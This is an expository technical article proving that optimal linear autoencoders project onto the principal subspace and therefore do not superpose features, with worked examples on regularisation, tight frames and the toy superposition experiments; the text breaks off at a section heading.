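# Why linear autoencoders learn principal subspaces and do not superpose features

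## The network, the data and the claim

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a shorter list of numbers and then rebuilds the input from that list. A linear autoencoder does both using only matrix multiplication and the addition of a constant. Principal component analysis (PCA), an older statistical method for the same task, finds the directions along which data vary most and discards the others. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, proved that a linear autoencoder with the lowest possible squared error keeps the same directions as PCA.

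Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found a second use for the theorem in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They asked whether a network can store more features than it has dimensions by letting features share directions, which they call superposition. Their baseline, a linear autoencoder, kept as many features as it had dimensions and dropped the rest. Adding one simple nonlinear function at the output was enough to produce superposition, provided that most features were zero most of the time. Explaining this difference takes some linear algebra, most of which can be shown in two- and three-dimensional pictures.

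### Features, encoder and decoder

A feature is one of the n quantities that the network has to represent, and x_i is the value of feature i. In a vision network, a feature might be the presence of a floppy ear, and in a language model it might be a reference to a particular famous person. It is hard to say what should count as a feature in a real network, and Elhage and colleagues offer three working definitions without committing firmly to any of them. Their toy model avoids this problem because the experimenters define each coordinate of the input vector x as one feature. An input with two features is then a point in a plane, and an input with three is a point in three-dimensional space.

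The bottleneck is a layer with m dimensions, where m is smaller than n. The encoder is an m × n matrix W that produces the bottleneck vector h = Wx. Column i of W, written w_i, is the direction of feature i, and a feature with value x_i adds x_i w_i to h. With three features and two dimensions, for example, h is a point in a plane and each w_i is an arrow in that plane. Three nonzero arrows in a plane cannot all be at right angles to one another, so either one arrow has zero length or at least two are not at right angles.

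The decoder maps the m bottleneck coordinates back to n numbers. In a linear autoencoder, it is a second matrix plus a constant vector b, the bias. Each feature's estimate is therefore a linear readout, meaning a fixed weighted sum of the bottleneck coordinates plus a constant. Elhage and colleagues use tied weights, so the decoder matrix is W^T, the transpose of the encoder matrix. They chose this because a single matrix makes clear which direction belongs to which feature. The readout of feature i is then the dot product of w_i with h (a measure of how far h points along w_i), plus b_i.

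Together, the two steps give x' = W^T W x + b, where x' is the reconstruction. The n by n matrix P = W^T W is the end-to-end map. Its rank is at most m, so in the three-feature example every reconstruction lies on the same plane, whatever the input.

### Interference and superposition

The entries of P show what happens to each feature. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, split the readout of feature i into a signal and an interference term, which in the linear case gives

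x'_i = ‖w_i‖² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i · w_j) x_j + b_i.

The first term is the feature's own value, scaled by the squared length of its arrow. The sum is interference, the part of the readout that comes from other features. Its coefficients are the off-diagonal entries of P. Features with perpendicular arrows do not interfere, because the dot product of their arrows is zero.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a picture of five features in two dimensions. Each feature is an arrow of length one, and the arrows are evenly spaced in a plane, like the points of a pentagon. Neighbouring arrows have a dot product of about 0.31, and arrows further apart have one of about −0.81. If feature 1 has the value 1 and the others are zero, the five readouts (with no bias) are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, so only the first matches its feature's value.

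A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Here it removes both readouts of −0.81, and a bias of −0.31 would remove the remaining errors but shrink the true value to 0.69. This filtering, which removes small unwanted contributions and keeps the large wanted one, depends on sparsity, the property that each feature is zero on most inputs. A ReLU cannot correct the readouts when features 1 and 3 both have the value 1, because their readouts fall to 0.19 each while the readout of feature 2, which is absent, rises to 0.62.

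Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions, so that features share directions, as in the pentagon. Some authors, including Prieto and colleagues, also require that a decoder can recover the features to a stated accuracy. This requirement matters once features are correlated.

### Why interpretability researchers care

Interpretability research studies a network's internals to work out what it computes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how early work examined one neuron at a time to find out what made it respond, and encountered polysemantic neurons, which respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts. One neuron in the vision network Inception v1 responds both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. A label for such a neuron explains little, and researchers increasingly study directions (or other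 shapes) in the whole layer instead.

Superposition would make polysemantic neurons unavoidable, because if a layer of m neurons carries more than m features, at least one neuron must take part in more than one feature. But polysemantic neurons do not imply superposition. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features stored along the two neuron axes of a plane, one per neuron. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular, and rotating them back separates the features completely. No rotation can do that for the five arrows of the pentagon. The definition of superposition therefore refers to feature directions, not neurons.

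Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* decomposed a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is linear, as Elhage and colleagues point out, so a proof that linear maps alone gain nothing from superposition narrows down which parts of a network could use it.

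### Squared error, projection and covariance

Squared error is the sum over features of (x_i − x'_i)², averaged over the data. For a single input point, this sum is the squared distance between the point and its reconstruction. When all reconstructions must lie on one plane, the best reconstruction of a point is the nearest point on the plane, found by dropping a perpendicular onto it. This mapping is called orthogonal projection. In two dimensions, for example, the point (3, 1) projects onto the horizontal axis at (3, 0), with a squared error of 1, and onto the diagonal at (2, 2), with a squared error of 2. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) describes the whole problem in these terms, with a cloud of points, a plane through the origin, and a loss equal to the sum of the squared distances from the points to the plane. Training a linear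 autoencoder amounts to tilting the plane to reduce this loss.

The plane passes through the origin only if the cloud is centred there; otherwise, the bias shifts the plane. Kunin and colleagues show that a linear autoencoder with a bias is equivalent to one without a bias on mean-centred data. For a given P, the best bias is the mean of the data minus P times that mean, so a feature that the network drops altogether comes out at its average value.

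The best tilt depends on the covariance matrix, an n by n table with the variance of each feature on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of features off it. Suppose two features each have a variance of 2 and their covariance is 1. They tend to rise and fall together, so the data points form an ellipse tilted at 45 degrees. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretch factor. The eigenvectors of a covariance matrix are the axes of the ellipse, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its axis. Here the long axis is the direction (1, 1), with variance 3, and the short axis is (1, −1), with variance 1. Projecting onto the long axis loses only the variance along the short one, giving an average squared error of 1. Projecting onto the axis of feature 1 loses all of feature 2, giving an average squared error of 2.

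The principal subspace is the m-dimensional space spanned by the eigenvectors with the m largest eigenvalues. Those eigenvectors are the principal components. Many other sets of vectors span the same subspace, just as many different pairs of arrows lying on a tabletop span the same plane. Minimizing squared error leads a linear autoencoder to the subspace but doesn't favor any particular set of vectors spanning it. As Kunin and colleagues explain, multiplying the encoder by any invertible matrix and the decoder by its inverse leaves the reconstruction unchanged. With tied weights, the only such changes are rotations and reflections of the bottleneck. Baldi and Hornik expected trained weights to look rather random for this reason, and thought this was the main reason earlier simulations had not made the link with PCA apparent.

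### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues built their data to imitate three properties they attribute to features in real networks: features are sparse, there are more of them than neurons, and some matter more than others. They describe the input x as the activations of an imagined larger network with a separate neuron for every feature. Each x_i is zero with probability S and is otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They use the same S for all features, and they say the choice of a uniform distribution is arbitrary.

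The probability that a feature is active is p = 1 − S. Each feature has a mean of p/2 and a variance of p/3 − p²/4, which is about 0.083 when features are always active and about 0.031 when they are active a tenth of the time. In the basic experiments the features are independent and have equal variances, so the covariance matrix is diagonal with equal entries on the diagonal. The loss ranks the features by an importance weight I_i. It is the sum over inputs and features of I_i (x_i − x'_i)², so an error on a feature with importance 1 adds twice as much to the loss as the same error on a feature with importance 0.5. For independent features, importance times variance plays the role that variance alone plays in ordinary PCA.

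The experiments compare two networks:

| | Bottleneck | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | h = Wx | x' = W^T h + b |
| ReLU output model | h = Wx | x' = ReLU(W^T h + b) |

The encoder and the step from h to the readouts are linear in both models. The only difference is that one model then applies a ReLU to the readouts. Elhage and colleagues justify the ReLU by noting that real networks apply an activation function when they use features to compute something.

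Their first experiment has 20 features and 5 dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. A larger version has 80 features, 20 dimensions and a ratio of 0.9. After training, the researchers inspect W^T W and two quantities for each feature. The first is the length of w_i, which is close to 1 if the network represents feature i and close to 0 if it does not. The second measures whether feature i shares its direction with other features. To calculate it, the researchers project all the other feature directions onto that of feature i and add up the squares. The total is zero if all the other feature directions are orthogonal to that of feature i.

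### The claim and its conditions

The claim has two parts. The first is that, among all linear autoencoders with an m-dimensional bottleneck, mean squared error is lowest when the end-to-end map P is the orthogonal projection onto the principal subspace. This holds whether or not the features are correlated.

The second part adds the assumption that features are uncorrelated. The axes of the data ellipse then line up with the features, and the m features with the largest variance span the principal subspace. P has ones on the diagonal for those features and zeros everywhere else. Because the off-diagonal entries are zero, features do not interfere with each other, and each feature outside the top m has an arrow of length zero, so there is no superposition. With two uncorrelated features of variance 2 and 1 and a single dimension, the network keeps the first feature and replaces the second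 with its mean. An exact tie in variance needs separate treatment, because a direction that mixes the tied features then does as well as one that keeps them apart.

Elhage and colleagues write that linear models "essentially perform PCA" and that it is never worthwhile for them to represent more features than they have dimensions. The second claim depends on four conditions.

- The measure of error is squared error. Under another measure, the nearest point of the plane need not be the best reconstruction.

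- The readout is linear. The ReLU output model has the same encoder and the same tied weights as the linear model, and superposition does appear in it.

- The features are uncorrelated. In the leaning ellipse above, with its covariance of 1, the best one-dimensional bottleneck stores both features along the same direction, and all four entries of P equal one half. Whether to call this superposition is a matter of dispute. Elhage and colleagues treat PCA as the alternative to superposition, whereas Prieto and colleagues argue that PCA on correlated features can itself count as a form of it.

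- Training reaches the optimum. The theorem identifies the lowest point of the loss, and gradient descent may stop elsewhere. Golikov, Gusev and Yarotsky (2026), in *A prism hierarchy of learning regimes in large linear autoencoders*, studied tied linear autoencoders in the limit of large size and found that some starting weights leave training trapped away from the PCA solution.

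## The best linear bottleneck is a projection onto the principal subspace

The encoder W and a separate n × m decoder matrix D affect the reconstruction only through their product P = DW, which again has rank at most m. Conversely, any n × n matrix of rank at most m can be written as such a product. Finding the best linear autoencoder therefore means finding the best matrix P of rank at most m and the best constant b.

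### The constant term absorbs the mean

Let μ be the mean of the data and let z = x − μ be an input's deviation from it. The error on that input is

x − x' = (I − P)z + [(I − P)μ − b],

where I is the identity matrix. The part in square brackets is the same for every input, while z averages to zero. Squaring the length of the sum gives the squared length of each part plus twice their dot product, and the dot product also averages to zero. This leaves

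average squared error = average of ‖(I − P)z‖² + ‖(I − P)μ − b‖².

Only the last term contains b, and it vanishes when b = μ − Pμ. This b is best for every P, so we can ignore the mean in the rest of the proof. The network then computes x' = μ + P(x − μ). It subtracts the mean, compresses and rebuilds the deviation, and adds the mean back. A second constant inside the bottleneck would not lower the error further because, as Kunin and colleagues show, the decoder turns it into a constant at the output, which merges with b.

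### The loss in terms of the covariance

The squared length of a vector v equals the trace of the matrix vv^T, where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. Here v is (I − P)z, and the average of zz^T is the covariance matrix C, so the loss becomes

L(P) = tr[(I − P) C (I − P)^T].

The ith diagonal entry of the matrix in square brackets is the mean squared error on feature i. The formula depends on the data only through C. Two data sets with the same covariance matrix therefore have the same best P, even if one is sparse and the other is not. For the one-dimensional case, *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026) proves that the best weight vector points along an eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, without assuming anything about the distribution of the data.

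### Why the top eigenvectors win

Number the eigenvalues of C from largest to smallest as λ_1, λ_2, …, λ_n, with perpendicular eigenvectors u_1, u_2, …, u_n of length one. None of the eigenvalues is negative, because they are variances. C therefore has a square root C^{1/2}, a symmetric matrix with the same eigenvectors and with the square roots of the eigenvalues. The loss is then the sum of the squared entries of

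C^{1/2} − P C^{1/2}.

The matrix PC^{1/2} has rank at most m, so minimizing the loss means finding the best approximation to C^{1/2} of rank at most m.

The Eckart-Young theorem solves this problem for any matrix. It uses the singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a matrix into rank-one pieces along perpendicular directions. Each piece has a size, its singular value. The closest matrix of rank m consists of the m largest pieces, and the squared error is the sum of the squares of the remaining singular values. For C^{1/2}, those squares are the eigenvalues of C, so the lowest possible loss is

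L_min = λ_{m+1} + λ_{m+2} + … + λ_n.

The orthogonal projection onto the principal subspace, P = U_m U_m^T, achieves this loss, where the columns of U_m are the first m eigenvectors. P also has the form W^T W, with W = U_m^T, so a network with tied weights can reach the same minimum as one with a separate decoder.

No other matrix does better. For a given decoder D, every reconstructed deviation lies in the column space of D. The best reconstruction of each deviation is the nearest point in that space, so the best P for that decoder is the orthogonal projection onto it. Baldi and Hornik derived the matching encoder, which is (D^T D)^{-1} D^T when the columns of D are independent.

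It remains to choose the space. Let t_i be the squared length of the projection of u_i onto it, which is 1 if u_i lies in the space and 0 if u_i is perpendicular to it. The loss is then

L = (1 − t_1)λ_1 + (1 − t_2)λ_2 + … + (1 − t_n)λ_n.

Each t_i lies between 0 and 1, and they sum to the dimension of the space, which is at most m. The loss is therefore lowest when t_i = 1 for the m largest eigenvalues and t_i = 0 for the others. If λ_m > λ_{m+1}, no other space achieves this loss.

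### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose three features each have variance 2. Features 1 and 2 have covariance 1, and feature 3 is uncorrelated with both. The rows of C are (2, 1, 0), (1, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2), and the total variance is 6. The eigenvectors point along (1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, −1, 0), with eigenvalues 3, 2 and 1.

With a two-dimensional bottleneck, the best network keeps the first two of these directions and has a loss of 1. The rows of P are (½, ½, 0), (½, ½, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The network reconstructs feature 3 perfectly and replaces the deviations of features 1 and 2 with their average, which gives a mean squared error of 0.5 on each.

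If the means of the features are 5, 1 and 3, the best constant is b = (2, −2, 0). For the input (7, 1, 3), the matrix P gives (4, 4, 3), and adding b gives (6, 2, 3). Feature 1 is 2 above its mean in the input and feature 2 is at its mean, but the network reconstructs each as 1 above its mean.

A network could instead keep two features and drop the third. All three have the same variance, so dropping any one gives a loss of 2. The table shows how a network that starts by dropping feature 2 can improve.

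| What the network does | Loss |
|---|---|
| Keeps features 1 and 3 and replaces feature 2 with its mean | 2 |
| Keeps features 1 and 3 and estimates the deviation of feature 2 as half that of feature 1 | 1.5 |
| Projects orthogonally onto the plane that contains the second network's outputs | 1.2 |
| Projects orthogonally onto the principal subspace | 1 |

The second network uses the correlation but still reproduces feature 1 exactly. Its outputs lie on the plane spanned by (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and they are not the points on that plane nearest to the inputs. Moving them to the nearest points adds a small error to feature 1 but reduces the error in feature 2 by more, which lowers the loss from 1.5 to 1.2. Tilting the plane until it contains (1, 1, 0) then lowers the loss to 1.

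### Who proved it, and under what assumptions

The matrix theorem is much older than the autoencoder. Eckart and Young (1936) were working on factor theory, a branch of psychological statistics, when they showed in *The Approximation of One Matrix by Another of Lower Rank* that the least-squares problem always has a solution, which is usually unique. A contributor to a mailing list archived by Netlib (1987) argued that the theorem should also bear Erhard Schmidt's name, because Schmidt had proved it for integral operators in 1907.

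Bourlard and Kamp (1988) applied low-rank approximation to neural networks in *Auto-association by multilayer perceptrons and singular value decomposition*. They showed that the nonlinearity in their networks' hidden units was useless and that linear algebra alone gives the best weights. Bourlard and Kabil (2022) retell the proof in *Autoencoders reloaded*. The centred training examples form the columns of a matrix X, and the network's outputs form another matrix. With p hidden units, the output matrix has rank at most p, so the best possible output is the SVD of X truncated to its first p terms. The optimal decoder and hidden activations follow from these terms.

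The original test of the theory used 60 speech vectors of 16 numbers each and a network with 5 hidden units. Bourlard and Kamp calculated the weights by SVD and then started backpropagation from those weights. According to Bourlard and Kabil, training could not reduce the error, and runs from random weights all ended with higher errors.

A year later, Baldi and Hornik credited Bourlard and Kamp with the analysis of the linear autoencoder but pointed out that it did not describe the rest of the loss surface. They looked for every set of weights at which the gradient is zero, and their proof also covers networks whose targets differ from their inputs. With a full-rank decoder, the gradient is zero only if P projects onto a space spanned by m of the eigenvectors. In the three-feature example there are three such spaces, with losses of 1, 2 and 3. The principal subspace gives the only minimum,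 and the other two give saddle points, where the loss still decreases in some direction.

They assumed that the covariance matrix is invertible, meaning that the data vary in every direction, and that its eigenvalues are all different. If feature 3 in the example never changed, its deviation would always be zero, so the entries of P that multiply it would have no effect on the loss, and many different matrices would share the minimum. Tied weights make P symmetric, which removes this ambiguity as long as the data vary in at least m directions. A later paper, *Multilayer Neural Networks for Reduced-Rank Approximation*, solved the general problem without assuming invertibility.

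The minimum does not require all the eigenvalues to be distinct, only a gap between λ_m and λ_{m+1}, which is what Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) assume in *Broken scale symmetries in undercomplete linear autoencoders*. Baldi and Hornik regarded both of their assumptions as harmless in practice, since a tiny change to the data can always separate equal eigenvalues. But equal eigenvalues are easy to create in artificial data. In the basic experiments of Elhage and colleagues, all n eigenvalues of C are equal, and only unequal importance weights make some features more useful to represent than others.

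### The subspace and the components

The theorem determines P but not the weights. All the best networks have an encoder GU_m^T and a decoder U_m G^{-1}, where G can be any invertible m × m matrix.

In the three-feature example, the simplest choice of G is the identity. The bottleneck coordinates are then the two principal components, and the encoder writes features 1 and 2 along (0.71, 0) and feature 3 along (0, 1). Now let G have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). Features 1 and 2 keep their directions, but feature 3 moves to (1, 1), only 45 degrees away from them. Feature 3 still does not interfere with the other two, because the new decoder cancels the overlap exactly and the entries of P linking feature 3 to them are still zero. The encoder viewed alone can therefore suggest interference that is absent from the reconstruction.

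With a separate decoder, then, the angles between encoder columns are not a reliable sign of interference. Tied weights avoid this problem because they restrict G to rotations and reflections, which preserve lengths and angles. They still leave considerable freedom: for a bottleneck of 20 dimensions, a general G has 400 free parameters and a rotation has 190. Bourlard and Kabil's formulas allow any invertible matrix between the encoder and decoder. The optimal encoder is therefore the transpose of the decoder only if that matrix is a rotation or a reflection, although they state the relation without this condition.

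Training without a penalty can also change G long after the network has learned the right subspace. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth studied stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step. Once P is the best projection, changing the encoder cannot reduce the error on any batch, because every reconstruction is already the nearest point in the subspace. Changing the decoder can still reduce a batch's error, because the batch's covariance differs slightly from that of the whole data set. The resulting decoder updates point in random directions and cancel on average, but their squared sizes add up, so the decoder weights slowly grow and the encoder weights shrink to match.

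For normally distributed data, the drift in each component depends on the product of its eigenvalue and the sum of the discarded eigenvalues. In the example, these products are 3 × 1 and 2 × 1, so the first component grows faster. Growth stops when larger weights would make training unstable. The reconstruction stays essentially the same throughout, but the lengths of the encoder's feature directions and the angles between them can change considerably. Tied weights prevent this drift in scale because the decoder cannot grow while the encoder shrinks.

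### What regularisation identifies

Plaut (2018) reported a theorem, backed by experiments, that the principal components could be read off a trained linear autoencoder, even though the freedom to choose G should have made this impossible. This puzzle led Kunin and colleagues to begin their study. Plaut's code turned out to include a penalty on the weights. Adding such a penalty to the loss, usually to discourage large weights, is called regularisation. Plaut retracted the theorem after corresponding with Kunin and colleagues, who then proved that the penalty explains the result.

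The penalised loss is

L(P) + α(‖W‖² + ‖D‖²),

where ‖W‖² and ‖D‖² are the sums of the squared entries of each matrix and α sets the strength of the penalty. To see how this restricts G, start with the encoder U_m^T and decoder U_m, and insert G and its inverse between them. If the singular values of G are g_1, …, g_m, the sum of the squared weights is

(g_1² + 1/g_1²) + … + (g_m² + 1/g_m²).

Each bracket is at least 2, and it equals 2 only when g_k = 1. The sum of squared weights is therefore smallest when all singular values of G equal 1, which means G is a rotation or reflection. The G that moved feature 3 in the example raises this sum from 4 to 6 without improving the reconstruction.

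Kunin and colleagues proved that the encoder equals the transpose of the decoder wherever the gradient of the penalised loss is zero. In their experiment with 20-dimensional synthetic data and a 10-dimensional bottleneck, the two matrices converged during training with this penalty, but not without a penalty or with a penalty on the product DW alone. This makes tied weights a less artificial assumption, since an ordinary penalty on the weights leads a network with a separate decoder to the same arrangement.

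The penalty also changes P. The best network multiplies each kept component by 1 − α/λ_i instead of reproducing it exactly, and it drops any component whose eigenvalue is below α. With α = 0.5, the factors in the three-feature example are 0.83 for the first component and 0.75 for the second. With α = 2.5, the network drops the second component even though the bottleneck has room for it.

These unequal factors give the decoder different singular values, so its SVD separates the components. Without a penalty, a decoder with tied weights has m singular values that all equal 1, and its SVD can return any set of perpendicular directions in the subspace. Kunin and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, with a nine-dimensional bottleneck. The directions obtained from the decoder matched the principal components, up to a change of sign, only when the network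 was trained with the penalty on both matrices.

A uniform penalty still leaves the bottleneck free to rotate, so its individual coordinates need not be principal components. Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020) removed this freedom in *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* by giving each bottleneck dimension its own penalty, with α_1 < α_2 < … < α_m. The best network puts the component with the most variance in the dimension with the smallest penalty, the component with the second most variance in the dimension with the second smallest penalty, and so on. If the largest penalty is smaller than λ_m, the only remaining choice is the sign of each component.

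The preference for the right order can be slight. With penalties of 0.1 and 0.5 in the three-feature example, the total loss is about 2.07 with the components in the right order and 2.11 with them swapped. Bao and colleagues describe the effect as weak, and gradient descent finds the subspace quickly but takes much longer to rotate the bottleneck into place.

Nested dropout gets the same ordering without penalising the weights. During training it switches off all the bottleneck dimensions after a randomly chosen one, so the network often has to reconstruct the input from only the first dimension or the first few. In the example, the first dimension alone gives a loss of 3 if it carries the first component, but 3.5 if it carries an equal mixture of the first and second. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) describes how the nested dropout loss identifies each component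 in order when the decoder's columns are perpendicular and have length one. The paper extends the method to sparse autoencoders, which have more hidden units than inputs but allow only a few to be active at once.

The exact link with PCA holds only for linear networks. *PCAE* (2026) explains that unequal penalties and modified losses of this kind do not recover comparable components in nonlinear autoencoders, because the variance left after reconstruction no longer divides among perpendicular directions in input space.

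## With uncorrelated features, the linear network keeps m and drops the rest

When features are uncorrelated, the covariance matrix is diagonal and its eigenvectors are the feature axes. The proof for subspaces then becomes a proof about features. The number t_i, which measured how much of the ith eigenvector lies in the chosen space, is now P_ii, the ith diagonal entry of the projection P. If v_i is the variance of feature i, the loss is

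L = (1 − P_11)v_1 + (1 − P_22)v_2 + … + (1 − P_nn)v_n.

The same limits apply to the P_ii as to the t_i, so the loss is lowest when P_ii = 1 for the m features with the largest variances and P_ii = 0 for the others.

If every diagonal entry of P is 0 or 1, every off-diagonal entry is 0. Column i of P is the projection of the ith feature axis, and its squared length is P_ii. If P_ii = 0, the whole column is zero. If P_ii = 1, the projection is as long as the axis itself, so the axis must lie in the space, and column i has a one in position i and zeros elsewhere. With tied weights, the encoder consists of m perpendicular arrows of length one and n − m arrows of length zero, so no feature interferes with any other.

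Importance weights change which features the network keeps, but the argument stays the same. Multiplying each feature and its estimate by √I_i turns the weighted loss into ordinary squared error on rescaled features with variances s_i = I_i v_i. The best network keeps the m features with the largest s_i, and its loss is the sum of s_i over the features it drops.

In the toy data, a feature that is active with probability p has variance v_i = p/3 − p²/4, so how often a feature is active affects whether the network keeps it. A feature active 1% of the time has about one twenty-fifth of the variance of a feature that is always active, so it needs about 25 times the importance to have the same priority. The variance peaks at p = 2/3, so if two features are equally important, a linear network keeps one that is active two-thirds of the time before one that is always active. This is because the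 bias already supplies the mean, and the feature that is always active varies less around its mean.

### When there is only one best network

The best P is unique if the mth largest s_i is larger than the next, which is the same gap condition as in the general proof. The gap is also necessary. *Unconstrained Stochastic CCA* (2023) proves that every best approximation is a truncated SVD, and Friedland states in *Generalized rank-constrained matrix approximations* that the truncated matrix is unique exactly when the mth singular value is larger than the next. Here the singular values are the square roots of the s_i.

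Ties elsewhere in the list still leave a single best P. Suppose five features have s_i equal to 4, 4, 1, 1 and 1. A two-dimensional bottleneck has one best P, which keeps the first two features. A three-dimensional bottleneck also keeps those two without interference, but its third dimension can point in any direction in the space of the last three features.

### The experiment with 20 features

In the first experiment of Elhage and colleagues, all 20 features have the same variance, and each is 0.7 times as important as the one before. This leaves a clear gap between the fifth s_i and the sixth, which is 30% smaller. The linear model kept the five most important features, as the proof predicts.

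The ReLU output model learned the same solution when features were always active, and features began to share directions only when they became sparse. Elhage and colleagues note that the linear solution does not depend on sparsity, provided that training optimizes the model well enough. This is true of P, but the biases of the 15 dropped features equal those features' means, so they fall from 0.5 when features are always active to 0.05 when they are active a tenth of the time.

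The importances also determine the network's loss. If it output only the means, its loss would be proportional to the sum of all 20 importances. The five features it keeps account for 83% of that sum, so the best linear network still has 17% of that loss. In the larger version, with 80 features, 20 dimensions and a ratio of 0.9, 12% remains. Superposition is worthwhile only if a nonlinear network can reduce this remaining loss.

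### The cost of a small overlap

To explain why the linear model leaves the remainder alone, Elhage and colleagues adapt a formula from work by Saxe and colleagues on how linear networks learn. With the variances written out, the loss of a tied linear network with the best bias is

L = Σ_i I_i v_i (1 − ‖w_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_i v_j (w_i · w_j)².

The first sum falls as the network represents more features, an effect they call feature benefit. The second sum is the error from interference. They derived their version for normally distributed inputs, but squared error depends on the data only through the covariance, so the formula holds for any uncorrelated features. When all features become sparser together, both sums shrink by the same factor, so the balance between them doesn't change.

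The fifth and sixth features in the experiment have importances of 0.168 and 0.118. Suppose the network adds an arrow of length one for feature 6, pointing opposite to the arrow of feature 5. In units of the common variance, this removes the loss of 0.118 on feature 6. But feature 6 now disturbs the estimate of feature 5, which adds a loss of 0.168, and feature 5 disturbs the estimate of feature 6, which adds 0.118. The added loss totals 0.286, more than the 0.118 removed.

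Making the arrow shorter does not help. If its squared length is a small number ε, the arrow lowers the loss by about 2 × 0.118ε = 0.235ε, but interference raises it by 0.286ε. Both amounts are proportional to ε, so the overlap increases the total loss however short the arrow is. The same holds for any pair of features j and k with s_j > s_k. Per unit of ε, the decrease is at most 2s_k and the increase is I_j v_k + I_k v_j. By the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, the increase is at least 2√(s_j s_k), which is more than 2s_k.

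This calculation shows only that a small change to a network that already keeps the right features can't lower the loss. The proof from the diagonal of P shows that rearranging all the arrows at once can't lower it either.

### Five features in two dimensions

For arrows of length one, there is a limit to how well any arrangement can avoid overlap. Shi and colleagues give the bound for n arrows in m dimensions, with n > m:

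Σ_{i≠j} (w_i · w_j)² ≥ n(n − m)/m.

The proof uses the eigenvalues of W^T W, which sum to n because the n diagonal entries are all 1. At most m eigenvalues are nonzero, so the sum of their squares is at least n²/m, reached when m of them equal n/m. This sum equals the sum of the squares of all the entries of W^T W. The diagonal entries contribute n, so the off-diagonal entries contribute at least n²/m − n = n(n − m)/m.

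Arrangements that reach this minimum are called unit norm tight frames. *Low coherence unit norm tight frames* (2018) states the theorem with the diagonal included, as a lower bound of n²/m that only tight frames achieve. In a tight frame, the arrows are spread evenly enough that their squared projections add up to the same total along every direction of the bottleneck. The regular pentagon is an example. Each arrow has a squared overlap of about 0.095 with each of its two neighbours and about 0.655 with each of the two more distant arrows, for a total of 1.5. Five arrows give 7.5, which is exactly 5 × 3/2.

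In this example, a linear network with tied weights compresses five uncorrelated features into two dimensions. Each feature has variance 1, and all are equally important. The table splits the loss into the part caused by missing or shrunken features and the part caused by interference.

| Arrangement | Missing or shrunken features | Interference | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No features represented | 5 | 0 | 5 |
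| Two features with a dimension each | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Two opposite pairs, fifth feature dropped | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Pentagon with arrows of length one | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Pentagon with arrows of squared length 2/5 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 3 |

The pentagon with arrows of length one is worse than representing nothing. It reproduces every feature at full strength, but interference gives it a loss of 7.5, compared with 5 for outputting the mean of every feature. The same is true whenever there are more than twice as many features as dimensions, since n(n − m)/m is then greater than n. For 20 equally important features in five dimensions, arrows of length one give a loss of at least 60, compared with 20 for representing nothing and 15 for keeping five features.

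### Shrinking the pentagon produces a tie

Much of that loss comes from using full-length arrows. If every arrow in the pentagon has squared length r, the loss is 5(1 − r)² + 7.5r². The minimum is at r = 2/5, where the two terms are 1.8 and 1.2. Their sum, 3, equals the loss from keeping two features and dropping three.

At this length, the pentagon's P is an orthogonal projection onto a plane, and when all variances are equal, every such projection gives the same loss. Shi and colleagues show that when the variances are all 1, no linear readout, tied or separate, can achieve a loss below n − m. A separate decoder can reach this minimum with the original pentagon by keeping the encoder's arrows at length one and multiplying the readouts by 2/5. The loss then falls from 7.5 to 3, a factor of n/m.

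In a linear network, superposition can therefore match the loss from dropping features, but it cannot achieve a lower one. Elhage and colleagues say that superposition is "never optimal" in a linear model. This is true for the unequal importances in their first experiment. When the s_i are equal, it is true only in the sense that sharing directions brings no advantage.

Training should usually produce ties of this kind when features are equally important and have equal variances. Only ten of the infinitely many planes through the five-dimensional feature space contain two of the feature axes. With tied weights, a gradient step on the average loss multiplies W on the left by an m × m matrix, which cannot change the space spanned by the rows of W. A network that starts with random weights therefore keeps its random plane, and training only adjusts the lengths and angles of the arrows until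 P is a projection. All five features end up with nonzero, overlapping arrows, and the loss is still 3.

Elhage and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a model with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. When features were always active, even the ReLU output model represented them with arbitrary directions. Counting nonzero arrows would be misleading there, so they estimated how many features the model had learned by summing the arrows' squared lengths.

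A tiny difference in variance does not guarantee one feature per dimension, because measured correlations are never exactly zero. With 10,000 samples, two independent features typically show a correlation of around 0.01. If their measured variances are 1.01 and 1.00 and their covariance is 0.01, the best single direction points about 32 degrees away from the first feature's axis. The diagonal entries of P are then 0.72 and 0.28, not 1 and 0. Compared with keeping only the first feature, this lowers the loss on those samples by only 0.6%, from 1 to 0.994. In practice, the network keeps one feature per dimension only if the gap between variances is large compared with the chance correlations in the sample.

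Tied weights can rule out a mixture of features that a separate decoder would allow at the same loss. Suppose feature 1 has importance 1 and variance 2, and feature 2 has importance 2 and variance 1. Both have s_i = 2, so with one dimension the loss is 2 whichever feature the network keeps. A mixture with both diagonal entries equal to one half can also reach a loss of 2, but only if P_12 is 0.71 and P_21 is 0.35, which puts more interference into the estimate of the less important feature. W^T W is always symmetric, so a tied network cannot produce these unequal entries and has to keep one feature or the other to reach that loss.

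### A fixed budget of m

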